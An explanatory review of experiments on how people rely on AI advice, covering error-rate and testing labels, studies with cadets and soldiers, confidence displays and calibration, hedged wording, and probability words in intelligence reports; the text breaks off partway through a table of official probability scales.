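Vicente and Matute compared "80% correct" with "20% wrong" in one of a set of three experiments. In it, 175 university students played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each image showed a tissue sample with dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended on which colour was more common. For 60 images, a label above the sample gave a simulated AI's diagnosis. It was right for 50 of them and wrong for the other 10, all of which had 40% dark cells and 60% light. The students then classified 25 more images without the AI.

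One group had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third had read nothing about its accuracy. Vicente and Matute had rounded the true error rate of 16.7% to 20%. At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong.

| What students read | Number | Errors on the 10 images where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same mix once the AI was off | Estimate of the AI's error rate |
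|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20% wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| "80% correct" | 52 | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| Nothing | 59 | 29% | 19% | 22% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors protects people better than emphasising accuracy. The averages do fall in that order, but the difference between the two wordings was far from significant (p = 0.997) in the second half of the assisted images, the only part where any two groups differed significantly. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations puts the advantage of the error wording at 7 points, with a 95% interval from 5 points worse to 19 points better.

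The conclusion rests on the error wording doing significantly better than saying nothing, while the success wording did not. This doesn't show that the two wordings differ from each other, because similar results can easily fall on opposite sides of a significance threshold. The experiment gives some support for telling people how often a system fails, but leaves open whether it matters if the figure is given as an error rate or a success rate.

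Other research on this question is divided. In 2005, Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan compared the same two wordings with people using an automated aid to spot a target letter among other letters. According to Vicente and Matute, the wording influenced how people used the aid. Kim and Song later tried both wordings with a desert survival puzzle and found no difference between them. However, people who saw a performance figure in either form accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions than people who saw none. Vicente and Matute's own data look more like Kim and Song's result than Lacson and colleagues'.

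The students' estimates suggest that stating an error rate does not work by correcting people's beliefs about the system. Those who had read nothing came closest to the true error rate, yet they followed the most wrong advice. Those who had read "80% correct" guessed an error rate of 35%. Among students who had read nothing, errors also rose between the first and second halves of the assisted images, while the AI continued to be right about nearly everything else. Errors in the other two groups stayed steady. Perhaps seeing a good track record makes people stop checking, and a stated error rate keeps them checking a little longer.

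Vicente and Matute then replaced the figure with a general warning. All 198 participants in the next experiment read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and about half also read that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. On images the AI got wrong, the warned participants made errors about 17% of the time and the others about 30%. Some of that gap may come from the praise, since the unwarned group read only the praise.

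The third experiment repeated this one with 243 people and added a group that worked without the AI.

| Errors on the mix that the AI got wrong | With the AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| Warned | 32% | 15% |
| Not warned | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The same warning had nearly halved errors before, but this time it hardly reduced them while the AI was on. Across the two experiments combined, the benefit was roughly 9 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 16. So a warning probably helps, but the warned participants in the third experiment still made eight times as many errors on these images as people who never saw the AI.

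The experiments could hardly have detected any harm from the warnings. People can do this task almost perfectly on their own, so they lose almost nothing by ignoring the AI. This means g in the break-even test was close to zero, and anything that made people warier would look beneficial. If an AI reads scans better than the clinician does, the same warning could prevent more corrections than errors. Vicente and Matute acknowledge this danger, citing work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias lowered people's trust in a fair model.

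An overall error rate such as "20% wrong" also gave the students no way to tell which verdicts to doubt. The AI was always wrong on one mix of cells and never wrong on the others. A notice that the system fails on samples with slightly more light cells than dark would have shown them which samples to check. None of the three experiments tried such a notice, although a developer who knows where a system fails could easily write one.

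### How much testing the system has had

A military buyer may not know a system's error rate in the conditions where it will operate, and may be able to say only how much it has been tested. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed such descriptions of testing to 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants had either ten or seven seconds to judge from the shape of its wings and tail whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten timed rounds. In most of these, a supposed team member suggested an identification after the participant had answered, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The team member was described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having undergone "extensive testing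 and training" for the task or "still undergoing testing".

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The "extensive testing" label added only about 1.7 percentage points. It had a larger effect on people who already trusted AI and on those who had done best in practice. People with a perfect practice score changed about 20% of their answers when told the AI was well tested and 16% when told it was still in testing.

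But paying attention to the label could not have made anyone more accurate. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether each suggestion was right, so about half the suggestions were wrong whatever their label. The participants did little better themselves, getting 53% of their practice rounds right when guessing would have scored 50%.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer training academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger.

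The two labels, "high confidence" and "low confidence", are easy to misunderstand. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reported that cadets looked at the tool's own confidence indicators, but the tool never gave a confidence level for any aircraft. Each label described prior testing, and that description was the same for easy and hard aircraft.

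| Mean switching rate | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Adviser an AI algorithm | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Adviser a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |

These are the average switching rates that Kahn and colleagues give for each condition. Their summary statistics, which count every decision where the final answer differed from the first, give much higher rates: 14% for cadets and 23% for the public. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Cadets switch a little over half as often as the public on either measure, so the comparison between the groups is more reliable than the rates themselves.

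Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, a difference of about four answers in every hundred, while the matched public hardly responded to the label. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is reasonable, but here too the well-tested adviser was right no more often than the other one. The result shows that cadets believe test reports. This is a good habit if the reports are honest and relevant to field conditions, but it would also benefit a vendor who described a weak system as extensively tested.

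Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* describes a survey in which American service members' trust in AI-enhanced technologies also depended on the machines' technical specifications, regulatory oversight and perceived effectiveness. The survey measured stated trust, though, so the cadets' behaviour is better evidence.

### Were the cadets better at telling good advice from bad?

Kahn and colleagues also looked at how often the advice misled people. They sorted the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, into four outcomes. "Following" the advice meant switching to it.

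| Outcome | Cadets (516 rounds) | Matched public (1,592 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Switched to right advice ("correct use") or did not switch to wrong advice ("correct reject") | 267 (51.7%) | 731 (45.9%) |

The random assignment implies that half the suggestions were right. If so, the last row divides into about 29 correct uses and 238 correct rejections for the cadets, and about 78 correct uses and 653 correct rejections for the public.

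Kahn and colleagues conclude that people in both groups were far more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. The 44% and 45% figures probably have little to do with aversion. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and 44% of all rounds had AI advice, so 236 cadets would have seen about 519 such rounds. That almost exactly matches the total in the table, and the same calculation works for the public. The table therefore seems to include rounds in which the participant and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.

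The figures for wrong advice are more reliable. Kahn and colleagues analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for practice scores, attitudes to AI, AI background, age and sex. Cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3% of these rounds (95% interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public in 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3). By the estimate above, both groups switched to the right answer in about one in ten rounds with right advice. If the cadets started with fewer wrong answers, as their practice scores suggest, they had fewer to correct, so they may have been readier than the public to accept good advice. Confirming this would require the participants' first answers.

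The reason the cadets did better is less clear. Kahn and colleagues suspect the cadets' training, which includes courses on AI, but say the study can't prove it. In the original nine-country survey, reliance on the AI rose and then fell as AI background increased, with switching rates of 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those in the middle and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the overconfidence of beginners. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, one would expect AI background to predict who followed wrong advice, but in the West Point analysis it did not.

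The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of practice rounds right and the matched public 52%. The analysis adjusts for this, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, in return for a small amount of course credit. Horowitz himself told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

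### Machine or person

The West Point comparison found no significant preference for human or machine advice in either group. In the full nine-country sample, people switched most often for a human analyst when the adviser had undergone extensive testing, but they switched more for the AI when the adviser was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an unready analyst. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to machines or a general deference to them.

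Soldiers deciding whether to approve a strike showed a clearer preference in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*. As the project is described in the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants would assess intelligence about a target, supplied either by an AI or by human analysts.

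According to the summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information eliminated this gap, but the abstract refers only to a reduction. A reader commenting on Schneier's post describes the added detail as three points of source data, shown only in the second experiment. If so, differences between the two experiments' participants could account for some of the change.

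Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky call this algorithmic aversion, but the participants who turned down the machine's targets may have been right to do so. An invented strike with uncertain intelligence has no correct answer against which to judge their choices.

The soldiers may also have been drawing a sensible inference from the label. A soldier who reads that an intelligence officer recommended a target can assume that somebody weighed the sources and will have to answer for the result, while the name of a software program implies neither. This is Sher and McKenzie's point about wording, applied to the source of the advice. If it holds here, the gap should be widest when a mistake would kill many civilians and should shrink once soldiers can see the sources for themselves, and both happened. A simple dislike of machines explains the shrinking gap less well, since the adviser was still a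 machine after the soldiers saw the sources.

Even so, the gap's disappearance doesn't show that soldiers used the detail well. Three lines of source data might help them tell a strong case from a weak one, or might just make every case look better documented. To find out, researchers would have to vary source quality and see whether approval fell when the sources were poor.

### Why the studies found so little deference

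Many legal scholars expect that commanders will eventually approve AI targeting recommendations without exercising their own judgement. Shereshevsky objects that these scholars rarely have evidence for this, and reports finding no automation bias in his own study. He is right that the assumption had gone largely untested, but his finding and the scholars' claim are about different things.

The experiment compared how often soldiers approved targets recommended by the machine and by a human officer. The difference between those rates doesn't measure how closely soldiers scrutinized the recommendations, so it can't show whether they were rubber-stamping them. Suppose soldiers approved 90% of the officers' targets and 80% of the machine's. They would show a clear preference for the officers, but they might still be approving targets from both without much thought.

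Measuring automation bias, in the sense of following wrong advice, requires cases with known answers. The tissue and aircraft experiments used such cases, and both found a lot of this bias. Unwarned participants got 35% of the misleading tissue samples wrong, against 4% for people without AI. The young public switched to the AI's wrong answer in 18% of easier aircraft rounds, even though they could have checked it. But the aircraft and targeting experiments did not find that people consistently defer more to advice because it comes from a machine. An officer who over-relies on software may over-rely on colleagues just as much. The software could still do more harm, because it can produce far more recommendations.

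The experiments also lacked some of the conditions that make deference most likely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time and there were only ten rounds, so nobody could get used to a reliable system. Participants also committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Both conditions differ greatly from those in press accounts of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, which describe operators approving recommendations in seconds.

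Deference can come from an organisation as well as from the person at the screen. Georgia Tech (2026) argues that lax rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias does. Similarly, Kahn and colleagues argue that if standard procedures instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the command is at fault for the resulting errors. A test of individual officers would miss these errors. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that targeting procedures are believed to differ between sectors and commanders. An experiment that gives every participant the same instructions removes this variation.

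Survey scenarios are well suited to measuring the effect of a label because researchers can assign it at random and keep everything else the same. The Israeli study tested 2,015 military personnel with a replica of a real interface, so it is strong evidence that the source of a recommendation matters to soldiers. It is much weaker evidence of how often they would approve a bad target in a real operation, where people can die and a superior may be waiting for the next target. Participants who know that researchers are watching, and who have read the news about AI in Gaza, may want to appear careful. On the other hand, they could be less careful than they would be on duty because the strike is imaginary.

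A more direct test of the rubber-stamp claim would give officers a long run of recommendations and little time for each. Nearly all the recommendations would be right, and the researchers would know which were wrong. Half the officers would believe that the recommendations came from a machine and half that they came from a colleague. The number of wrong targets approved would show how far the officers had stopped checking, and the difference between the groups would show how much of this was due to believing that the source was a machine.

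## Showing how confident the system is

Unlike the West Point testing label, a confidence figure can change with each case, from 95% for one scan to 60% for the next. In principle, the operator can use it to decide which advice to check, but how well this works depends a lot on how the software calculates the figure.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into fixed categories, such as "cancer" and "no cancer". It gives each category a probability, and the confidence figure is usually the probability of the most likely one. With only two categories, the figure can't fall below 50%, because the other category would then be more likely. A confidence of 55% is therefore close to a coin toss, though an operator may take it for a middling score on a scale from 0 to 100.

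A language model writes free text and has no fixed categories. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, describe three ways of getting a confidence figure from one:

- Developers can read off the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, as it wrote.
- They can ask the model to state how confident it is.
- They can put the same question to the model several times and measure how well the answers agree.

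These methods can give different figures for the same answer. A word may have a low probability only because another would do as well, as with "begins" and "starts". When a model states its confidence, it generates that statement just as it generates the answer, and the statement may be no more reliable. A model that answers the same question several times can make the same mistake each time.

### Calibration

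A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so the system should be right on 90% of the cases it marks 90%. In this invented example, three systems each judge 100 cases, get 80 right, and show an average confidence of 80%.

| System | Higher-confidence cases | Lower-confidence cases | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 cases at 90%: 54 right (90%) | 40 cases at 65%: 26 right (65%) | 0 points |
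| B | 60 cases at 90%: 48 right (80%) | 40 cases at 65%: 32 right (80%) | 12 points |
| C | 100 cases at 80%: 80 right (80%) | None | 0 points |

The calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, averaged over all cases. For system B it is (60 × 10 + 40 × 15)/100, or 12 points.

System B looks fine to anyone who compares only the averages, but its confidence figures are useless for deciding which cases to check. System C is perfectly calibrated but no more useful, because it reports its average accuracy for every case. An operator needs figures like system A's, which are accurate and differ between safe and doubtful cases.

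### The argument for showing it

The usual argument for showing confidence is that operators can follow the advice when confidence is high and rely on their own judgement when it is low. Suppose system A gets 80 of 100 cases right, including 54 of the 60 where its confidence is high, and an operator is right 75% of the time on both high-confidence and low-confidence cases. If the operator follows the system on the 60 high-confidence cases and decides the other 40 alone, they get 54 and 30 right. The total of 84 is better than the system's 80 or the operator's 75.

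With system B, the same policy gives 48 + 30 = 78, which is worse than accepting everything. The policy can also fail with system A. If the cases that are hard for the AI are also hard for the operator, the operator might be right on 85% of the high-confidence cases and 60% of the others, which is still 75% overall. The policy then gives 54 + 24 = 78, again worse than accepting everything.

The argument for showing a confidence figure holds only if the figure is calibrated, operators act on it, and they do better than the AI when its confidence is low.

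Even a calibrated figure needs care when the operator disagrees with the advice. Let c be the AI's chance of being right in a case and h the operator's. With two possible answers and independent errors, the AI's chance of being right once the two disagree is

c(1 − h) / [c(1 − h) + h(1 − c)].

If the operator is right 75% of the time (h = 75%) and disagrees with the AI, a recommendation with a stated confidence of 90% has a 75% chance of being right, and one with a stated confidence of 60% has a 33% chance. If the operator is right 90% of the time, the AI's 90% drops to 50%. The displayed confidence is therefore too high for a skilled operator who has already reached a different answer.

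### Pilots and crowd workers

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with a neural network that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

The pilots who saw updated confidence figures had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. In Sarter and Schroeder's earlier icing experiment, pilots had followed wrong advice even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. A low or falling confidence figure may have given pilots a reason to take that feel seriously. Because they could also see for themselves how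 the aircraft responded, they had a fair chance of judging better than the system when it was unsure.

The best-known later test, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), had a different result. The researchers asked 72 crowd workers to guess whether people in 1994 American census data earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation. Depending on their group, participants then saw the AI's prediction, its confidence, both or neither, and chose between their own answer and the AI's. The confidence message showed how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers checked that these figures were well calibrated.

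When the model's confidence was above 80%, people who could see the confidence figure chose the AI's answer more often than those who couldn't. Among people who couldn't see it, the rate of switching to the AI's answer hardly varied with the model's confidence. But seeing the figure didn't make the final answers significantly more accurate.

The crowd workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 75% of the time. The AI was more accurate at every level of confidence, including the lowest, so on average participants could do no better than accept all its recommendations. Showing them a low confidence figure could only encourage them to keep their own answers, which were usually worse. When the AI's confidence was high, people seldom disagreed with it, so showing the figure could correct few mistakes.

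Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status from it and telling participants that it lacked this information. This made no significant difference to how often they chose the AI's answer. The advantage was small, since marital status added only about one percentage point to the model's accuracy. Each combination of conditions also had just nine people, too few to detect a modest benefit.

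Clinicians could resemble either the pilots or the crowd workers. A doctor at the bedside can learn things by examining the patient that the model doesn't have. A radiologist reading the same images as the software may struggle with the same ones, and a low confidence figure then indicates little more than that the case is hard. Before buying a display, a hospital could find out which group its staff resemble by checking how accurate they are on the cases where the AI is least confident.

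### When the number is wrong

The pilots' display has had few successors with professionals. Most later experiments on miscalibrated figures used lay people and tasks like puzzles or photographs. (Prinster and colleagues tested physicians in 2024, but mainly to compare explanations.)

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people chose which of three cities a photograph showed. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80% depending on the group.

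| | 60% stated | 70% stated | 80% stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Participants who noticed that the confidence was too low or too high | 29% | – | 26% |

When the displayed confidence was ten points too high or too low, the advice lost at least about 40% of its benefit. Li and colleagues' measure of following wrong advice rose from 28% to 41% when the figure was too high, and their measure of rejecting right advice rose from 73% to 83% when it was too low. These rates can't have the same denominator as the adoption rate, so only the changes between groups mean much. They estimate that the overconfident display raised people's accuracy by about 3 points through greater adoption but lowered it by about 6 through mistaken adoption, which is the trade-off in the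 break-even test.

Most participants thought the AI's confidence figures were about right when they weren't. In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice answer. About three-quarters now recognised the problem, but their decisions were no better overall. They should have added or subtracted ten points from the confidence figures, but instead they lost trust in the predictions, although the AI was as accurate as before. Those with the overconfident AI followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often.

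In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found an even larger effect of calibration. Their 184 participants solved logic puzzles with both calibrated and miscalibrated confidence scores. Accuracy rose by 20% with calibrated scores (95% interval 18 to 23) and by 2% with miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). People tended to accept wrong recommendations made with high confidence and to reject right ones when a miscalibrated score was low. They also rated the system as more useful when its confidence was high, so a vendor who relies on customer ratings has an incentive to overstate confidence.

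However, exaggerating the AI's confidence doesn't always hurt. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people decided more accurately when the AI appeared more confident than it really was. This would make sense if the AI was more accurate than the people and they would otherwise have ignored it. A designer who inflates the confidence figures on purpose is relying on the AI to remain more accurate than its operators in every kind of case that matters. The designer is also relying on the operators not finding out, since people in Li and colleagues' second experiment discounted good advice once they knew about the exaggeration.

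### Confident accusations

People sometimes reject an AI's confident judgment. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 members of the public read accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, some of them untrue. A fictitious AI rated each account from −50 (very confident it was deceptive) to 50 (very confident it was truthful). Participants knew that the AI was right either 54% or 89% of the time.

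People followed the more accurate AI more closely. But they departed further from a verdict the more confident it was, particularly when the verdict was deception. Letting people adjust the AI's verdicts either reduced accuracy or had no effect.

Loconte and colleagues point to people's overconfidence in their ability to spot lies, their tendency to assume honesty, and the social cost of calling someone a liar. Arithmetic could also explain part of the result. Someone who answers 10 whatever the AI's verdict is 15 points from a verdict of −5 and 55 points from a verdict of −45, but only 35 points from a verdict of 45. A steady lean towards belief would therefore look like a special resistance to confident accusations.

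The researchers assigned the confidence figures at random, so, as with system B, a very confident verdict was right no more often than an unsure one. Participants therefore lost nothing by ignoring the figures. They did lose by departing from the AI's verdicts, whatever the stated confidence, because the AI was right 89% of the time.

The result still matters for intelligence work, where an analyst may have to decide whether a source is lying. Loconte and colleagues tested lay people with nothing at stake, and an analyst whose job is to suspect sources might not start by assuming honesty. But the result is a reason not to assume that a higher confidence number always makes people rely more on the advice. The accusation in the advice, or the action it recommends to the operator, can affect reliance more than the number does.

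### What language models say about their own confidence

The experiments with incorrect figures are important partly because developers can't easily make the figures correct. Zhang and colleagues' census model was well calibrated, but language models often aren't.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested several models on a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out. The models' word probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but their choices were right 53% of the time. The calibration error fell from 44 points to 15 when the model was asked separately how likely each piece was. Even then, a randomly selected right choice had higher confidence than a randomly selected wrong one only about 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

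The models' stated confidence also failed to reflect one major source of error. It fell, as it should, when the person's description was vague. But when similar-looking pieces were present, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, while their stated confidence barely changed. If the same is true of diagnosis, stated confidence would be least helpful when two diseases look alike, which is when a doctor would most want a warning.

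A model's numerical confidence rating can also be less accurate than its words. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, short stories in which an object was in one of several boxes. In some stories the clues left more than one box possible, so the correct response was to express doubt. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of these stories when it could choose between words like "is" and "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, where only a 5 counted as certain.

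Qwen3-4B is far smaller than current leading models, and the researchers tested it without the step-by-step reasoning that tends to reduce overconfidence. They also asked for a confidence rating without first having the model answer, which may have made the ratings less reliable. The experiment shows that the way a developer asks for confidence can change the result severalfold, but not that numbers are worse in general. A hospital would therefore have to test the exact format that its staff will see.

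When a person and an AI agree, the AI's confidence score makes no difference to the decision, so poor calibration can go unnoticed. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. The teams answered first and then saw two AI suggestions with confidence scores. When the players and the AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to pick the right answer worked hardly better than chance. In one case, a system gave the wrong chemical element with 93% confidence while another gave the right one with 87%.

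The players were experts at the task, though not clinicians or officers. The question writers designed the questions to target the weaknesses of both people and AI, so everyday questions might produce better results. Still, some of the problem would remain with ordinary questions and perfectly calibrated systems, because a system's stated confidence is less reliable when a knowledgeable person disagrees with its answer.

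### Answering without knowing

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often they do this on factual questions from a broad range of subjects. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it either answered wrongly or declined to answer (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, a large improvement for OpenAI's models.

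These rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59% answers about 18 of the other 30 wrongly and declines 12, so about one in five of its answers is wrong. A model with a rate of 10% answers 3 wrongly and declines 27, so about one in 24 of its answers is wrong. An operator can rely on the second model's answers far more safely, even though both models give the same number of correct answers.

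### Hedges, and what people take them to mean

Well-placed doubt can make people much less likely to accept an AI's mistakes. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recordings of the puzzle game and asked whether they would accept the AI's choice of piece. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong choices and couldn't tell them from right ones. When the messages described the piece precisely and expressed doubt whenever the choice was wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong choices and 74% of the right ones.

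The researchers could place the expression of doubt so well only because they already knew which choices were wrong. When they used the model's own uncertainty to place the same expression, it could do more harm than good, because that uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying mistakes and people still relied on the hedges. A developer who adds "I'm not sure" to an assistant's answers should therefore first check how often it appears on wrong answers.

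Confident wording is at best a weak sign that an AI system's answer is correct. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to say how certain it was while answering exam questions in five languages. About 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. In a separate baseline, it got about 19% of the English questions and 24% of the Mandarin ones wrong overall. Strong wording was therefore a modest sign of a better answer from GPT-4o, but it did not indicate better answers from two smaller Llama models.

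Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, so deleting "certainly" from an AI's advice won't make it sound cautious. In their own experiment, bilingual people deciding whether to rely on trivia answers were more likely to disregard a hedge in Japanese than in English. Intelligence agencies have tried to prevent such differences by tying probability words to numerical ranges.

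Small changes in phrasing matter within a language too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty reduced it less. The comparison nearly isolates the effect of wording, since both phrases express doubt about the same answer.

People disagree about what confidence percentages measure, even though numbers seem exact. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so the user didn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

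In a follow-up experiment with 5,151 lay people, confidence labels and percentages slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy an answer seemed. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, and people were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. The experiment measured ratings rather than decisions, but it suggests that a bare "85%" is poor design for an untrained operator. The number's meaning is at least clearer in Zhang and colleagues' message, which gives how many times out of ten the model is right in similar cases.

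### Marking the answer, the step or the word

A diagnosis from a language model may contain a dozen claims, some much more likely to be correct than others. A single confidence score for the whole answer can't show which claims are doubtful, so marking confidence separately for each claim seems natural.

Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 people and eight medical questions, chosen to be too hard for most lay people. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could check them by searching the web or following links. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and another saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a number for the uncertainty of each step in the reasoning, and a fourth saw red shading on individual words, darker where uncertainty was higher.

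Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often. The bar and the diagram did not change agreement, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also checked outside sources less. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate.

The displays differed in visual design and in the source of their confidence estimates, as well as in level of detail. The shading came from word probabilities, while the bar and the diagram came from the model's own statements of confidence. Villavicencio and colleagues kept these differences because real products would have them, but this means the results cannot be attributed to detail alone. People may have read a mostly unshaded answer as mostly verified, although the shading shows only how predictable the words were.

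The drop in checking is the most worrying result for medicine. The diagram's figures came from the same model as the answer, so someone who consulted them instead of an outside source had no independent evidence. The AI was wrong often enough that looking things up would usually have been worth the effort. A specialist who could judge each step might use the diagram better, for instance to find the one step worth looking up, but the experiment did not test specialists.

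## Words for probability in intelligence reports

A radiologist who doubts a system's "probably malignant" can often check it with a biopsy, but an intelligence analyst may never learn whether a foreign government was planning an attack. If a warning leads the threatened country to reinforce its border, the attack may not come even though the warning was right. Even when outcomes are known, it takes about 50 judgements, by the usual statistical standards, to tell a source that is right 70% of the time from one that is right half the time. Operators therefore have little chance to learn whom to believe, or what a particular adviser means by "likely".

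Intelligence also passes through several people before anyone acts on it. An analyst writes a report, an editor shortens it, and an adviser sums it up for a minister who has never met the analyst. At each step, someone has to work out from the words how probable the writer thought an event was.

### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to produce such estimates, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. The other members of Kent's board had approved the same wording, but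 when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that gave "almost certain" a value of 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" a value of 75%, give or take 12, with matching terms for odds below even. They cut their original 11 phrases to five because intelligence data couldn't support such fine distinctions. They reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled that writers must never strengthen it with a word like "serious".

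Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected that the chart gave language a false precision. Their best argument was that readers who didn't know the chart's definitions would read the words loosely, however strictly writers used them. Kent admitted this was true and gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

A survey published alongside Kent's essay suggests that his pessimism was only partly justified. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. For "probably", 90% of the analysts gave odds within ten percentage points of the most common answer, which was 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% came that close to the most common answer. Policy officers tended to assign lower odds than analysts did, so a warning could make an event seem less likely to them than the analysts intended.

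### The official scales

*Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives the scale that American agencies now use. It comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), gives the British scale.

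| American term | Range | British term | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
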